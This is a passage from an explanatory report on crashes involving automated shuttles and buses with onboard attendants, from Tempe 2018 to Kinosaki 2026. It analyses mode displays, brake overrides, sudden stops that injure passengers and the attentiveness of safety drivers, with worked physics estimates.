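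The attendant's choice of SLOW DOWN was defensible. Toyota told attendants to use it when a pedestrian might step into the road, and to use the emergency stop if an obstacle was likely to come too close. When an attendant pressed the emergency stop, the control room told every other shuttle to pull in at a nearby stop, and a specialist had to come out to restart the halted shuttle. Attendants still pressed it 45 times in service between 7 July and 26 August.

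Lack of training is not a good explanation either. Attendants had about 33 hours of driving practice at a Toyota facility, 98 hours of online teaching and roughly two months of preparation in the village. They rehearsed near misses in a simulator and learned to keep the left hand just beside the emergency stop. The video shows this attendant gripping the top of the control panel with his right hand in the last second before the collision.

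### Blame and the remedy

Tokyo police treated the attendant as the driver. Jiji Press reported in *選手村事故、書類送検 自動運転バス操作のトヨタ社員* (2022) that they referred him to prosecutors in January 2022 on suspicion of negligent driving causing injury. Investigative sources told Jiji Press that he had admitted the allegation and that police had found no problem with the vehicle's function or structure.

The committee's task was to prevent accidents, not to assign responsibility, and it listed both the attendant's late judgement and the arrangements at the junction as causes. Toyota had asked for traffic signals at every crossing, but the organisers had refused, citing cost and later the lack of a power supply. Toyota thought this junction needed six guides, and it had two. The security company that employed them had read "shuttle priority" in the organisers' manual and told its staff to hold pedestrians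 back, while Toyota and the organisers believed that pedestrians had priority. The committee also thought the unusual controls might have affected how the attendant responded, and called for simulator experiments to find out.

These findings do not contradict the police, since a Level 2 system leaves the person responsible for watching the road and he did react late. But the delay was about a second, at a junction whose safety depended almost entirely on his reacting in time. Toyota had presented the e-Palette in 2019 as equivalent to Level 4, which the committee suspected had misled some of the people working around it.

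The service restarted on 31 August. Toyota made the warning sound louder, and the organisers raised the number of guides from 6 to more than 20, with separate groups for vehicles and pedestrians. Attendants took over acceleration, braking and stopping. The BBC reported that each shuttle would carry two safety staff instead of one.

Giving the attendant more control made sense because of what GO did, even though he had just made a mistake. He had been responsible for predicting what pedestrians would do, but he could only release the shuttle and then try to stop it. With control of the speed, he could cross slowly when he was unsure. Regulating the speed also takes attention away from the pavement, which is a good reason to have a second person watching. Toyota did not say whether the automatic brakes would remain active when the attendant controlled the speed.

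### Whitby, where manual mode turned the protection off

Less than four months later, the same question arose in Canada after a much worse crash. At about 3:50 pm on 16 December 2021, an eight-seat Olli shuttle heading south on Watson Street West in Whitby left the road and hit a tree. The 23-year-old attendant, the only person aboard, was critically injured. Durham Region Transit confirmed that the shuttle was not in service at the time. By January 2022 the attendant had left hospital, and police expected him to recover fully.

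Police found that the shuttle had been in manual mode before and during the crash. According to Global News, they said this meant the hazard mitigation systems designed for automated mode were disabled. The attendant was therefore driving without help from the shuttle's obstacle sensors.

Nobody has published how fast the shuttle was going when it crashed or why the attendant lost control. The chief executive of AutoGuardian, the contractor that ran the project and trained the attendants, called it "operator error". *What autonomous shuttle setbacks in Whitby and Toronto tell us about safety* (Yakub, 2022) quotes her as saying that he had not followed the training precisely. She did not say which instruction he had broken, and her company had an obvious interest in that explanation. A medical problem, a steering fault or something in the road would fit the published facts equally well.

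Toronto was testing a similar shuttle at the time, an Olli 2.0, which could travel at up to 20 km/h in automated mode and 40 km/h in manual mode, according to the City of Toronto's *West Rouge Automated Shuttle Trial Case Study*. If the Whitby shuttle had the same limits, switching to manual mode both removed the obstacle braking and doubled the top speed.

Doubling the speed does more than double the danger. The kinetic energy of a vehicle is

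E = ½mv²

where m is its mass and v its speed. The speed is squared, so a shuttle at 40 km/h has four times the energy of the same shuttle at 20 km/h. A vehicle that hits a tree at 20 km/h hits it as fast as if it had fallen 1.6 metres. At 40 km/h the equivalent fall is 6.3 metres.

Braking distance also quadruples when speed doubles. If the brakes slow the shuttle at 3 m/s², it needs about 5 metres to stop from 20 km/h and about 21 metres from 40 km/h, once braking begins.

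Obstacle braking might not have saved the attendant. Suppose the shuttle left the road at 40 km/h and its sensors detected the tree 10 metres ahead. If the automation took 0.2 seconds to apply the same brakes, the shuttle would still have hit the tree at about 32 km/h. At 20 km/h, it would have stopped more than 3 metres short of the tree. These distances are invented, but the example shows why a manual mode that keeps obstacle braking still needs a speed limit low enough for the shuttle to stop in time.

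The region ended the project on 2 February 2022, after the crash and after Local Motors, which made the Olli, went out of business in January. Toronto's partners had already ended their own project.

### Speed, braking and letting go

A faster manual mode has practical uses. Shuttles have to get to and from their depots, and on Toronto's route, where the posted limits were 40 and 50 km/h, cars would have queued behind or overtaken a shuttle held to 20 km/h. Toronto's project team concluded that deliberately mixing manual and automated driving might be appropriate where the automation could not handle every part of a route. But a shuttle that travels at 40 km/h in traffic needs the same protection and controls as other vehicles travelling at that speed. A shuttle without them could travel to and from its depot by tow truck, as the one in Las Vegas did, or keep to its automated speed limit.

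A minor collision in Tokyo in 2020 shows that manual braking can make matters worse if it cancels automatic braking. On 10 March, a company now called BOLDLY was preparing a trial with a Navya Arma in the Marunouchi business district. The transport ministry's *自動運転実証実験中に発生した交通事故の概要* gives the sequence. The shuttle was pulling in towards a stop and began to slow for a parked vehicle. Its sensors then briefly lost track of the vehicle, and the shuttle sped up. The attendant applied a weak manual brake. Immediately afterwards, the sensors picked up the vehicle again and the automation commanded strong braking, but the attendant's intervention cancelled the command. About half a second later the attendant switched to strong braking, and the shuttle touched the parked vehicle while still slowing.

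Navya found no fault in its shuttle and concluded that it would have stopped in time if the attendant had left the automatic brakes alone or pressed the emergency stop at once. Navya may be right, but either would have been hard for an attendant whose shuttle was accelerating towards a parked vehicle and who could not have known that the sensors were about to recover. After its own inquiry, BOLDLY blamed both the intervention and the unstable detection that prompted it.

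The Arma had a function called Assisted Manual Driving, which keeps the sensor-triggered brakes active in manual mode. BOLDLY had agreed with Navya to leave it switched off. After the collision, BOLDLY decided to use it and also introduced a senior qualification that attendants on public roads must renew every six months. The function looks like the better safeguard, because it doesn't depend on anyone choosing the right brake in half a second. More generally, when a person and the automation both command braking, a shuttle should apply the stronger of the two commands.

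The effect of letting go of the controls matters just as much. In Las Vegas, releasing Navya's controller applied the brakes. On the e-Palette, one press of the GO button started the shuttle, which then kept going until it received a command to stop. If the attendant in Tokyo had needed to hold GO down for the whole crossing, he could have started braking by releasing it as soon as he had doubts. He would still have had to notice Kitazono, but he would not have had to find another button.

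The shuttle must also stay where the person left it. In 2025 the driver of a self-driving bus serving the World Exposition in Osaka stopped it manually in a waiting area and got out. The bus then moved off by itself and hit a wall, according to Japan Today's *Self-driving bus at Osaka Expo has minor collision with wall*. Nobody was aboard. Osaka Metro, the operator, took five buses out of service while it looked for the cause.

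### Which mode was active

On 27 February 2026, a Tokyo government shuttle bus struck the kerb of a central reservation near Shin-Kiba station with its right front wheel. The bus, a Minibus 2.0 made by the Japanese company Tier IV, was running at Level 2 with a driver and two passengers aboard. Nobody was hurt, and the only damage was scratches on the wheel. The city's port bureau published *シャトルバス（自動運転機能レベル２搭載）の接触事故の発生について* (2026) the same day. The bureau was still investigating the cause, including whether the bus had been in automated or manual mode.

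Because of this uncertainty, Tokyo put ordinary buses on the route and postponed a separate trial on its Toei city buses, due to start on 1 March. Those buses used the same type of system, and Tokyo might have had no reason to delay their trial if the driver had been steering. The Machine Record lists no later finding on the mode or the cause. Bus Magazine reported in *先進モビリティが東京都・海の森公園と新木場駅を結ぶシャトルバスの自動運転実証実験に参画* (2026) that a new automated trial was due on the route, with another developer's vehicle.

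Two similar accidents suggest that it need not take long to find out which mode a bus was in. In Komatsu, on Japan's west coast, an automated bus scraped a kerb at the station on 13 May 2026. The next day, the city's notice *自動運転バスの縁石との接触事故の発生と今後の対応について* (2026) reported that the bus had been in automated mode and that its logs showed a late steering response. When a bus on the same service hit a kerb again on 18 August, the city reported the mode the same day. Tier IV was one of the companies investigating both accidents. The comparison is slightly unfair to Tokyo, because its accident happened at 4:20 in the afternoon and the bureau may have published its notice before anyone had read the logs. Establishing the cause takes longer. For the May accident in Komatsu, according to the city's follow-up notice of 28 July, it involved inspecting the steering and re-enacting the accident at the depot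 and the station.

A driver should know the mode without reading a log. One who wrongly believes that the automation is on will wait for the bus to brake or steer, and it won't. The opposite mistake is also dangerous, since a bus the driver believes is in manual mode may move off by itself. Low ratings from some of the Hamburg attendants suggest that the mode is not always obvious. During a trial in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, the Minibus 2.0 sometimes failed to change into automated mode because of a system fault. There is no evidence that this happened at Shin-Kiba, but it shows why a display should confirm the mode the vehicle is actually in, not just the one the driver selected. A distinct sound at every change would help, because the driver should be looking at the road.

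Investigators need a log of every command from the person and from the automation, with the time of each and which one the vehicle followed, because a record of the mode alone leaves out important facts. The e-Palette was in automated mode throughout, yet the attendant decided when it would start and was the first to slow it. In Marunouchi, the important fact was that the automation had commanded strong braking and the shuttle had not carried out the command. The log also has to survive the emergency stop, so the system must write data immediately or the recorder must have its own battery. After the Tokyo inquiry, the committee recommended that vehicles store such data reliably, and noted that investigators will have no driver to interview when nobody is aboard.

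### Letting a person override the brakes

Keeping the obstacle brakes on in manual mode has a drawback, because the sensors also react to harmless things. If nobody can override them, a plastic bag or an overhanging branch can hold up a shuttle indefinitely. The guides in the athletes' village would also have held up shuttles throughout the day.

Drivers often need to take over. Kumamoto's *自動運転実証事業結果について* reports that the city's buses drove themselves for 85.1 percent of the time or distance (it does not say which) during a trial in autumn 2025. The figure was 90.7 percent excluding trips that drivers had to complete entirely by hand because of system faults. The remaining problems included parked vehicles that the bus could not get past and ambulances that it needed to make way for.

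Overriding the brakes is also sometimes the safer choice. A shuttle that has stopped on a junction because of a false detection is in danger until somebody moves it. An attendant trying to back away from a reversing truck needs the shuttle to move even if its rear sensors register a puddle as an obstacle.

The first argument against the override is that the attendant checks the road at one moment, but the protection stays off for some time afterwards. In Tokyo, nobody was crossing when the attendant pressed GO, but five seconds later Kitazono turned, and the system was still ignoring the pavement. Attendants who override false alarms dozens of times a day may also start pressing the button out of habit. The Tokyo attendant pressed it before his shuttle had stopped, although he appeared to look both ways first.

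A narrow override is probably better than a ban. It should apply to one obstacle or one small area, end when the attendant releases the button, and leave every other sensor active. If the override is merged with manual mode, as it apparently was on the Olli, an attendant who only wants to steer also loses automatic braking.

Even a narrow override needs a low speed limit. The e-Palette's close-range sensors still worked after GO, but they detected Kitazono only when he was 50 cm away. At 1.2 metres per second, he would cover that distance in about 0.4 seconds. If the automation takes 0.2 seconds to apply the brakes and they slow the shuttle at 3 m/s², it can stop in the remaining time only from about 2.3 km/h or less. The e-Palette was travelling at more than 6 km/h, and it also had to brake gently enough that its passengers wouldn't fall.

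Such a limit would slow shuttles down. At 2.3 km/h, a vehicle as long as the e-Palette takes about 14 seconds to clear a crossing 4 metres wide, compared with less than 6 seconds at 6 km/h. In the athletes' village, where shuttles ran every 5 to 20 minutes and the organisers had closed the roads to general traffic, a 9-second delay at a busy crossing would hardly have mattered. The delay matters more on a public road, because drivers stuck behind a slow shuttle may try to overtake it on the crossing.

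## Columbus 2020, Gothenburg 2026 and Kinosaki 2026, where the vehicle braked or steered by itself

Attendants mostly intervene when the automation fails to do something, for example by not braking for a pedestrian. Sometimes, though, the automation causes the danger, by braking so hard that passengers fall or the vehicle behind runs into the shuttle, or by steering towards a wall. The braking or steering is then often the first sign of an emergency, and at shuttle speeds it can be over in a second or two.

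### A fall at 11 km/h in Columbus

On 20 February 2020 an EasyMile shuttle in Linden, a residential part of Columbus, Ohio, stopped suddenly while travelling at 7.1 mph (11 km/h). One of its two passengers slipped from her seat to the floor and sought medical attention. WOSU, a local public broadcaster, described her injuries as minor. The service, called Linden LEAP, had begun carrying passengers that month.

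Smart Columbus, the city programme that ran the service, reports in *Putting Safety Management Plan into Practice* (2024) that EasyMile traced the incident to a slight deviation in the steering, much as a steering wheel might slip in a driver's hands. The shuttle constantly checked its own condition against a set of rules called the safety chain and stopped whenever it broke one. The incident happened as the shuttle pulled away from a stop, according to Smart Cities Dive (2020).

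The attendant had no realistic chance of preventing the fall, because the shuttle would have stopped before an attendant understood what was happening. EasyMile did not publish the braking rate, but a shuttle braking at 3 m/s² stops from this speed in about 1.1 seconds and 1.7 metres.

EasyMile called the stop "the safest response" and said that subways and trams brake more abruptly. A shuttle with unreliable steering should stop, but it does not always need to stop that fast. Braking at 1 m/s², it would have stopped in about 3 seconds and 5 metres. The extra 3 metres could be dangerous if the shuttle were veering towards people on the pavement, but would matter much less if the steering were slightly off on a clear road. Matching the braking to the size of the fault and to what is nearby would make more sense.

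### Why passengers fall

When a vehicle brakes, the floor slows a standing passenger's feet while the rest of the body keeps moving. If the passenger faces forward and stays rigid, they topple when

a > g·d/h

where a is the braking rate, g is gravity (9.8 m/s²), d is the horizontal distance from the body's centre of mass to the toes and h is the height of the centre of mass. With d at 15 cm and h at 1 metre, the limit is about 1.5 m/s², half the rate of the 1.1-second stop above. People can withstand more than this by bending their knees, stepping forward or gripping a rail, but they need a moment to do it, and a sudden stop doesn't give them one.

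Passengers on forward-facing seats slide off when

a > μ·g

where μ is the coefficient of friction between clothing and seat. On a smooth seat with a coefficient of 0.3, that happens at about 2.9 m/s², unless the passenger braces with their feet. Where seats face each other, hard braking presses one row into its backrests and tips the other row forward. A seat belt solves the problem for people who are sitting and wearing it. It does nothing for people who are standing.

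### Why a leaf can cause an emergency stop

The Columbus shuttle had not mistaken anything for an obstacle, but many other sudden stops come from false detections. Smart Columbus names insects and other vehicles' exhaust as possible triggers, and Ahlström and colleagues add snow, dust, rain and leaves. The Linköping shuttles they studied relied on lidar and satellite positioning because their cameras were turned off due to protected sites along the route. A leaf close to a lidar produces a real reflection, and those shuttles had no camera image to check it against.

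Designers accept false stops because missing a person would be much worse. If p is the probability that a reflection comes from a real obstacle, it is worth braking when

p > F / (F + M)

where F is the harm from stopping for nothing and M is the harm from failing to stop for something real. If M is 99 times as large as F, the system should brake whenever it is at least 1 percent sure. At that threshold, 99 of every 100 stops are for nothing. These numbers are invented, but any system that weighs harms in this way will often stop for nothing if its sensors cannot tell leaves from legs.

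False stops are also often hard stops, because the object seems very close. At the Columbus speed, the shuttle can stop for an obstacle 5 metres ahead by braking gently, at 1 m/s². If the system mistakes an insect for an obstacle 1.5 metres ahead, the shuttle has to brake at 3.4 m/s², which is enough to tip a standing passenger over.

Better sensors would allow designers to raise the threshold without putting pedestrians at greater risk. Until then, reducing false stops means accepting a slightly greater chance of failing to stop for someone. F should include injuries to passengers, not just inconvenience. Ahlström and colleagues report that the Linköping shuttles gave priority to people outside, which is sensible when someone is there, but false stops can harm passengers.

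### NHTSA's suspension and the conditions for resuming

On 25 February, NHTSA, the US regulator, stopped EasyMile from carrying passengers. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the order covered 16 shuttles in 10 states while the agency examined "safety issues related to both vehicle technology and operations". The shuttles could still drive without passengers, and according to ITS International's *NHTSA suspends EasyMile's passenger operations*, EasyMile ran test loops to investigate the cause.

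In May the agency cleared EasyMile to resume once it had made the agreed changes. WCBE's *Feds Allow Autonomous Shuttle Firm To Restart Operations* (2020) mentions software updates among them. Smart Columbus lists

- an audio message reminding passengers that the vehicle can stop suddenly,
- more signs,
- more safety training for attendants,
- an alternative manual remote for the attendant,
- monitoring of attendants' performance, and
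- seat belts on every vehicle.

The seat belts would probably have prevented the fall if the passenger had worn hers. The message and signs might have helped a little by prompting her to hold on, but attendants were already trained to remind passengers to do that, and people soon stop listening to a recording. The new remote and the performance monitoring may have been useful for other reasons, but neither would have made a difference in a stop that lasted about a second.

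EasyMile also changed the safety chain, within established safety limits, to cause fewer sudden stops. This deals with the cause more directly than anything an attendant could do. Smart Columbus still warned that the changes would not prevent every sudden stop and told passengers to expect them.

Columbus attendants were also trained to spot outside conditions that might trigger a stop and to make adjustments to prevent it. That could prevent a stop caused by a cloud of exhaust or an overhanging branch, but not the one on 20 February, which came from a steering fault inside the vehicle that an attendant watching the road could not have foreseen.

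### A tram behind the bus in Gothenburg

In Columbus the only person at risk was inside the shuttle. Hard braking can also surprise the driver behind, as it did in Gothenburg, Sweden, on 25 May 2026, when a self-driving bus on line 169 braked and a tram ran into the back of it. The bus had made its first trip with passengers about an hour earlier. The Straits Times' *Self-driving bus in Sweden crashes with tram on first day* reports that the bus had been driving in the city centre without passengers since the end of March, and that a driver was on board to take control if necessary.

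The transport company Vy operated the bus, a Karsan e-ATAK with an automated driving system by Adastec. The Swedish Transport Agency released Vy's internal investigation in November 2026, and The Machine Record summarises it. The bus was in automated mode on Aschebergsgatan when an amphibious tour bus came the other way. The safety driver pressed the brake lightly. The tour bus passed close to the centre line, and the automation responded with hard braking that took the bus from 27 km/h to a standstill in 2.84 seconds. The tram, which was travelling at 28 km/h about 12 metres behind, ran into the bus at about 22 km/h.

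These figures give a mean braking rate of about 2.6 m/s² (7.5 ÷ 2.84) and a stopping distance of about 10.7 metres. The braking rate is well above the limit for a rigid standing passenger, though a driver braking for a child might easily brake harder.

They also give a rough idea of how the tram driver reacted. If the 12 metres is the gap when the hard braking began, the tram had nearly 23 metres in which to stop. If its brakes slowed it at 2.5 m/s² once they took hold, it must have travelled at full speed for about 18 metres, or 2.3 seconds, before slowing to hit the bus at 22 km/h. Those 2.3 seconds include noticing the stop, reacting to it and waiting for the brakes. With the same delay, the tram driver would have needed a gap of nearly 20 metres to stop short of the bus.

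Vy concluded that the tram had probably been too close but that the hard braking might have disrupted traffic. Both conclusions look right. If the bus had braked half as hard, it would have needed about 21 metres to stop, and on the same assumptions the tram would have stopped about 3 metres short of it. The register's summary doesn't give the distance to the tour bus when the automation reacted, so it is unclear whether the bus had 21 metres in which to stop.

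### Could the driver have cancelled the braking?

It is unclear from the summary whether the driver could have cancelled the braking, for example by pressing the accelerator or switching to manual mode. The summary does show that the automation could still brake harder when the driver pressed the brake lightly. In Marunouchi, by contrast, a weak manual brake cancelled the automation's strong braking. Applying the stronger of the two braking commands is still the better rule, but it protects against collisions with what is in front of the vehicle, and in Gothenburg the tram was behind.

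Even with a working override, the bus driver would have had to use it quickly. The figures in the table depend on the assumptions that the bus holds its speed once its driver releases the brakes and that the tram driver reacts exactly as in the estimate above.

| Driver releases the brakes after | Speed of the bus at that point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 17 km/h | The tram stays nearly 5 metres clear |
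| 1.5 seconds | 13 km/h | The tram stays about 1.5 metres clear |
| 2 seconds | 8 km/h | The tram hits the bus at a relative speed of about 11 km/h |
| Never | 0 km/h | The tram hits the bus at 22 km/h |

The driver therefore had a little over a second and a half to respond. A driver whose foot is already near the pedals can press one in less than a second, but deciding what to do would take up most of the available time. The driver had to recognise that the automation was braking too hard, remember or check that a tram was close behind, and judge that the tour bus would stay on its own side.

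Misjudging the tour bus could have led to a worse collision than the one that happened. A driver who released the brakes after 1.5 seconds would have been heading at 13 km/h towards a large oncoming vehicle, and a head-on collision would have combined the speeds of both. The tour bus did pass, but the driver could not have been sure at the time that it would. It was reasonable to let the automation finish braking, especially as it might have detected something the driver hadn't. Cancelling the braking would have been sensible only if the driver had already looked in the mirror and could see that the tour bus had enough room.

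The driver had a better opportunity to intervene before the hard braking. Gradually slowing the bus to 15 km/h would have forced the tram to slow down too. An automatic stop from that speed takes only 3.3 metres, and a tram travelling 12 metres behind at the same speed could have stopped in time even with a delay of 2.3 seconds. The driver's light braking was the right idea, but it was too late or too gentle to make enough difference.

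A similar collision in Japan led to new instructions for attendants. On 30 January 2025, an automated bus on a test run in Kumamoto was turning left at a junction when it detected a pedestrian who had strayed off the pavement. It slowed and stopped, and a route bus hit it from behind. Kumamoto's *自動運転バスの事故状況及び今後の対応について* (2025) reported no fault in the automated driving system. The city decided that its buses should keep stopping for pedestrians in the road, but that the person aboard should steer manually where the surrounding traffic made that advisable. Taking control in this way is sounder than cancelling an emergency stop, because the attendant acts before the automation has begun to brake.

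### A stone wall in Kinosaki

An automated vehicle can also steer towards an obstacle that was not in its path. On 9 November 2026, a self-driving bus scraped a stone wall in Kinosaki Onsen, a hot-spring resort in the Japanese city of Toyooka, on its first day with passengers. According to The Machine Record's *An autonomous bus struck a stone wall on its first day*, the bus detected an oncoming large truck and steered left to avoid it. The six passengers and two crew were unhurt. The Kobe Shimbun's *豊岡・城崎温泉街の自動運転バス 物損事故で実証運行休止* (2026) also reports the contact with the wall, and adds that the city suspended the trial until it could confirm that the bus was safe.

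The vehicle, an 11-seat ROii from the South Korean company Autonomous A2Z, had never run in Japan before. Mynavi News' *豊岡市、城崎温泉街で自動運転バスの実証運行を開始* (2026) described the city's plan for a Level 2 service at no more than 20 km/h, with an operator and an assistant always aboard. 吉田 (2026) reported in *城崎温泉街で自動運転バスの実証運行 豊岡市が11月から実施へ* that the operator would be able to drive the bus. Test runs were due to begin in mid-October.

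The bus hit the wall even though two people were aboard, and the register's account does not mention any braking or steering by the crew. The operator may have tried to intervene too late, or may have trusted the bus to fit through the gap. It would be wrong to blame the crew without knowing which.

The operator may have had very little time to react. A bus travelling at 20 km/h at an angle of 5 degrees to the road moves sideways at about half a metre per second. If the wall was half a metre away, the bus would have reached it about one second after turning to that angle. A slight turn to make room for a truck also looks normal at first, so the operator could see that it was a mistake only once the bus had crossed most of the gap to the wall.

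The operator could more easily have avoided the problem by stopping before the bus met the truck. The bus could not have steered into a wall while stationary, and the truck driver, who was facing forwards, could have edged past or waited. The bus was to make only three trips a day, so the delay would hardly have mattered. The operator would have needed to recognise the narrow stretch in advance, but a rule to stop there for any large oncoming vehicle would have removed the need for that judgement. But the city was running the trial partly to find out how the automation coped with such streets, and it would learn less if the operator stopped the bus every time.

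ケータイ Watch's *KDDIなど6者、兵庫県「城崎温泉」で自動運転バスの実証運行 持続可能な観光・地域交通を目指す* (2026) gave 4 December as the planned last day of the Kinosaki bus trial. On 5 December, the Kobe Shimbun reported that the city thought it would be difficult to restart the service before the end of the year.

### When a person takes the wheel back

In other Japanese accidents, the driver did respond. In December 2020 an automated bus in Hitachi was travelling at about 30 km/h on a straight stretch when its steering wheel swung sharply to the right. The driver braked and steered promptly, according to the transport ministry, but the bus still hit a guardrail. The three people aboard, none of them passengers, were unhurt. Before the trip, the developer had restarted only one of the two devices that gave the bus its position. When the bus switched to the other device about 50 metres into the journey, it steered by out-of-date information.

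Out-of-date position data caused a worse accident in Hachioji, in western Tokyo, in August 2025. According to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *八王子市（高尾地区）における自動運転バスの衝突事故* (2025), a bus with a driver aboard suddenly turned left at about 20 km/h and hit a roadside tree at about 10 km/h. Three of the 15 people aboard were slightly hurt. Investigators traced the turn to a design flaw present since development and found that the collision-avoidance function had not worked.

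Drivers can usually judge whether to override steering more easily than whether to override braking. If a bus brakes for no visible reason, it may have detected a child the driver cannot see, so the driver has reason to hesitate. Turning off a straight road towards a guardrail is almost certainly an error, and the driver should steer back at once. The Hitachi driver seems to have done so but was still too late.

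Designers could give drivers more time by limiting how quickly the automation may turn the wheel. If the sideways acceleration builds up at a steady rate j, then after a time t the bus has moved sideways by

y = j·t³/6

For the bus to drift no more than half a metre in 2 seconds, the lateral jerk j must be at most about 0.4 m/s³. The driver would still need some extra room to bring the bus back. This limit suits a straight road, like the one in Hitachi, but would make tight corners impossible. At 15 km/h, a bus would take about 3 seconds to reach the lateral acceleration needed for a bend with a radius of 15 metres, and would have left the road by then. The limit should therefore apply only to departures from the planned path. It would still restrict necessary swerves, though a slow bus can usually brake instead.

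Taking control early does not always prevent a collision either. In Otsu, near Kyoto, a driver took over from an automated bus in August 2020 because it seemed to be getting too close to a pavement fence during a U-turn. The transport ministry found that the driver intervened about 8 seconds before the contact and that the switch to manual mode went smoothly. The driver then crept forward at 4 km/h or less, checking the mirrors, but misjudged the width of the bus and hit a fence post. The automated driving system had no fault. The turn needed almost full steering lock, and the bus's position when the driver took over halfway round left hardly any room for error. It would have been safer to stay stationary and get someone to guide the bus from outside.

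### What the attendant can do before and after

Attendants have so little time to react to an automatic manoeuvre that they are most useful before one begins. They travel the same route all day, so they can learn where the vehicle tends to brake and where it passes close to walls or parked cars. The company can then tell them to slow down before those places or drive through them manually.

An attendant who slows down early also has to look behind, because they can't allow for the tram if they haven't seen it. The Linköping attendants often didn't look. A mirror or rear-view screen beside the forward view would make the check easier.

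An attendant does not need quick reactions to keep passengers seated. Before the shuttle leaves each stop, the attendant can make sure that everyone is sitting with their belt fastened, including anyone who has just boarded and may still be looking for a seat. The shuttle may brake just after pulling away, as the one in Columbus did. Attendants also need to protect themselves, because sudden braking can throw them to the floor if they are standing to help a passenger, leaving nobody to supervise the vehicle.

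After a sudden stop, the attendant has to look after the passengers and prevent a second accident. Smart Columbus convened an independent panel after the fall in Linden and adopted several of its suggestions. Attendants would tell passengers what was happening, and would move the shuttle only in manual mode and generally only when a supervisor or the police told them to. Each shuttle would also carry an orange triangle to warn drivers approaching from behind. Restricting when attendants can move the shuttle preserves evidence and keeps them from restarting a faulty vehicle, but it should not keep a shuttle on tram tracks when another tram is approaching. In Gothenburg, the crew rolled the damaged bus to a better place to wait for the tow truck.

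The attendant should also check on each passenger individually, because people may not notice an injury straight away. On the day of the Gothenburg collision, a spokesman for the public transport company said nobody had been hurt. Vy's investigation later recorded that passengers had gone to emergency care on their own initiative to be checked.

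## Tempe 2018, where the safety driver had full controls and was not watching

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had the controls that the shuttle attendants in Las Vegas and Tokyo lacked. She sat in the driver's seat of a Volvo XC90 and could switch off the automation at any moment by braking, steering or accelerating. Uber told its drivers to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake pedal, but Vasquez was looking down towards her phone.

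### The last six seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the collision from the car's data and cameras. The car had been in automated mode for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) on an 11.2-mile (18 km) test route. Herzberg was crossing from the left, away from any pedestrian crossing.

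| Seconds before impact | System's classification of Herzberg | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | None yet | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detects Herzberg |
| 5.2 | Other | The system treats her as stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | The system again treats her as stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | The system predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | The prediction switches back and forth |
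| 2.6 | Bicycle | The system treats her as stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | The system predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | She is partly in the car's path, and the system plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Steering round her is no longer possible, and the system holds back braking for 1 second |
| About 1 | Bicycle | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds, and the system plans to slow down gradually |
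| 0.02 | Bicycle | Vasquez turns the wheel, which switches off the automation |
| 0 | | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) |
| 0.7 after | | Vasquez brakes |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software could not correctly predict her path. It predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. After each change, it treated her as a new, stationary object. When a classification lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would move along the lane, as a car or a cyclist would. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a pedestrian crossing, although its safety drivers routinely encountered such people and trained for this on a closed course.

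### Why the car did not brake

Uber had limited the automation to braking at 7 m/s² and to increasing that braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. If avoiding a collision needed more than this, the system waited 1 second before acting, in case it had detected a false hazard or the driver took over. It did not alert the driver when this wait began. If the car still could not avoid the collision within the limits after the wait, the system sounded an alarm and slowed gently. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

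So the safety driver was the only protection in the emergencies that needed the hardest braking. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond.

Removing the 1-second wait alone would not have prevented the crash. At the permitted rate, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. By a rough calculation, the car would have hit Herzberg at 49 to 56 km/h instead of 63, depending on whether the new braking added to the slight slowing already under way for a planned turn. After the crash, Uber removed the wait and let braking build up four times as fast. With both changes, the car would have hit her at about 36 km/h.

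The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the collision or made it much less severe, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo thought the two sets of radars would interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham, a British research centre, restaged the collision with a dummy and found that the system either avoided it or slowed the car considerably. Uber eventually changed its radar frequency, agreed with Volvo which command should take priority, and left the Volvo system on.

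### How long an attentive driver would have had

Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to Scripps News. The car's footage seems to support her, since Herzberg appears only about 2 seconds before the impact, but investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see much better than the video suggests. A police officer driving the same car could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 637 feet (194 metres) before the impact point. An ordinary driver may not notice a pedestrian from that far away, because the officer was driving at only 5 mph and knew what to look for.

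Even an attentive driver might have missed Herzberg at first, because the car was still coming out of a bend when the radar detected her. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds and 74 metres before the impact. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight would have stopped in time.

The agency's figure for the time available to react looks slightly cautious. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 9 m/s² needs 20² ÷ (2 × 9), or about 22 metres, to stop. That leaves 52 metres, or 2.6 seconds, to notice Herzberg and brake. The agency appears to have subtracted the car's whole stopping time from the time to impact, although a car takes longer to cover the same distance when braking. On either figure, an alert driver with a foot over the pedal had a good chance of stopping, and braking slightly late would still have reduced the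 impact speed.

Vasquez looked up about 1 second before the impact. Even if she had braked fully half a second after looking up, a very quick reaction, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 48 km/h.

The safety driver spent 34 percent of the time that the car was moving looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, and looked there 23 times in the last 3 minutes before the crash. A television programme had begun streaming on the phone at 9:16 pm, before the car reached the public road. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its log showed no input in the last 19 minutes.

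### Watching for something that rarely happens

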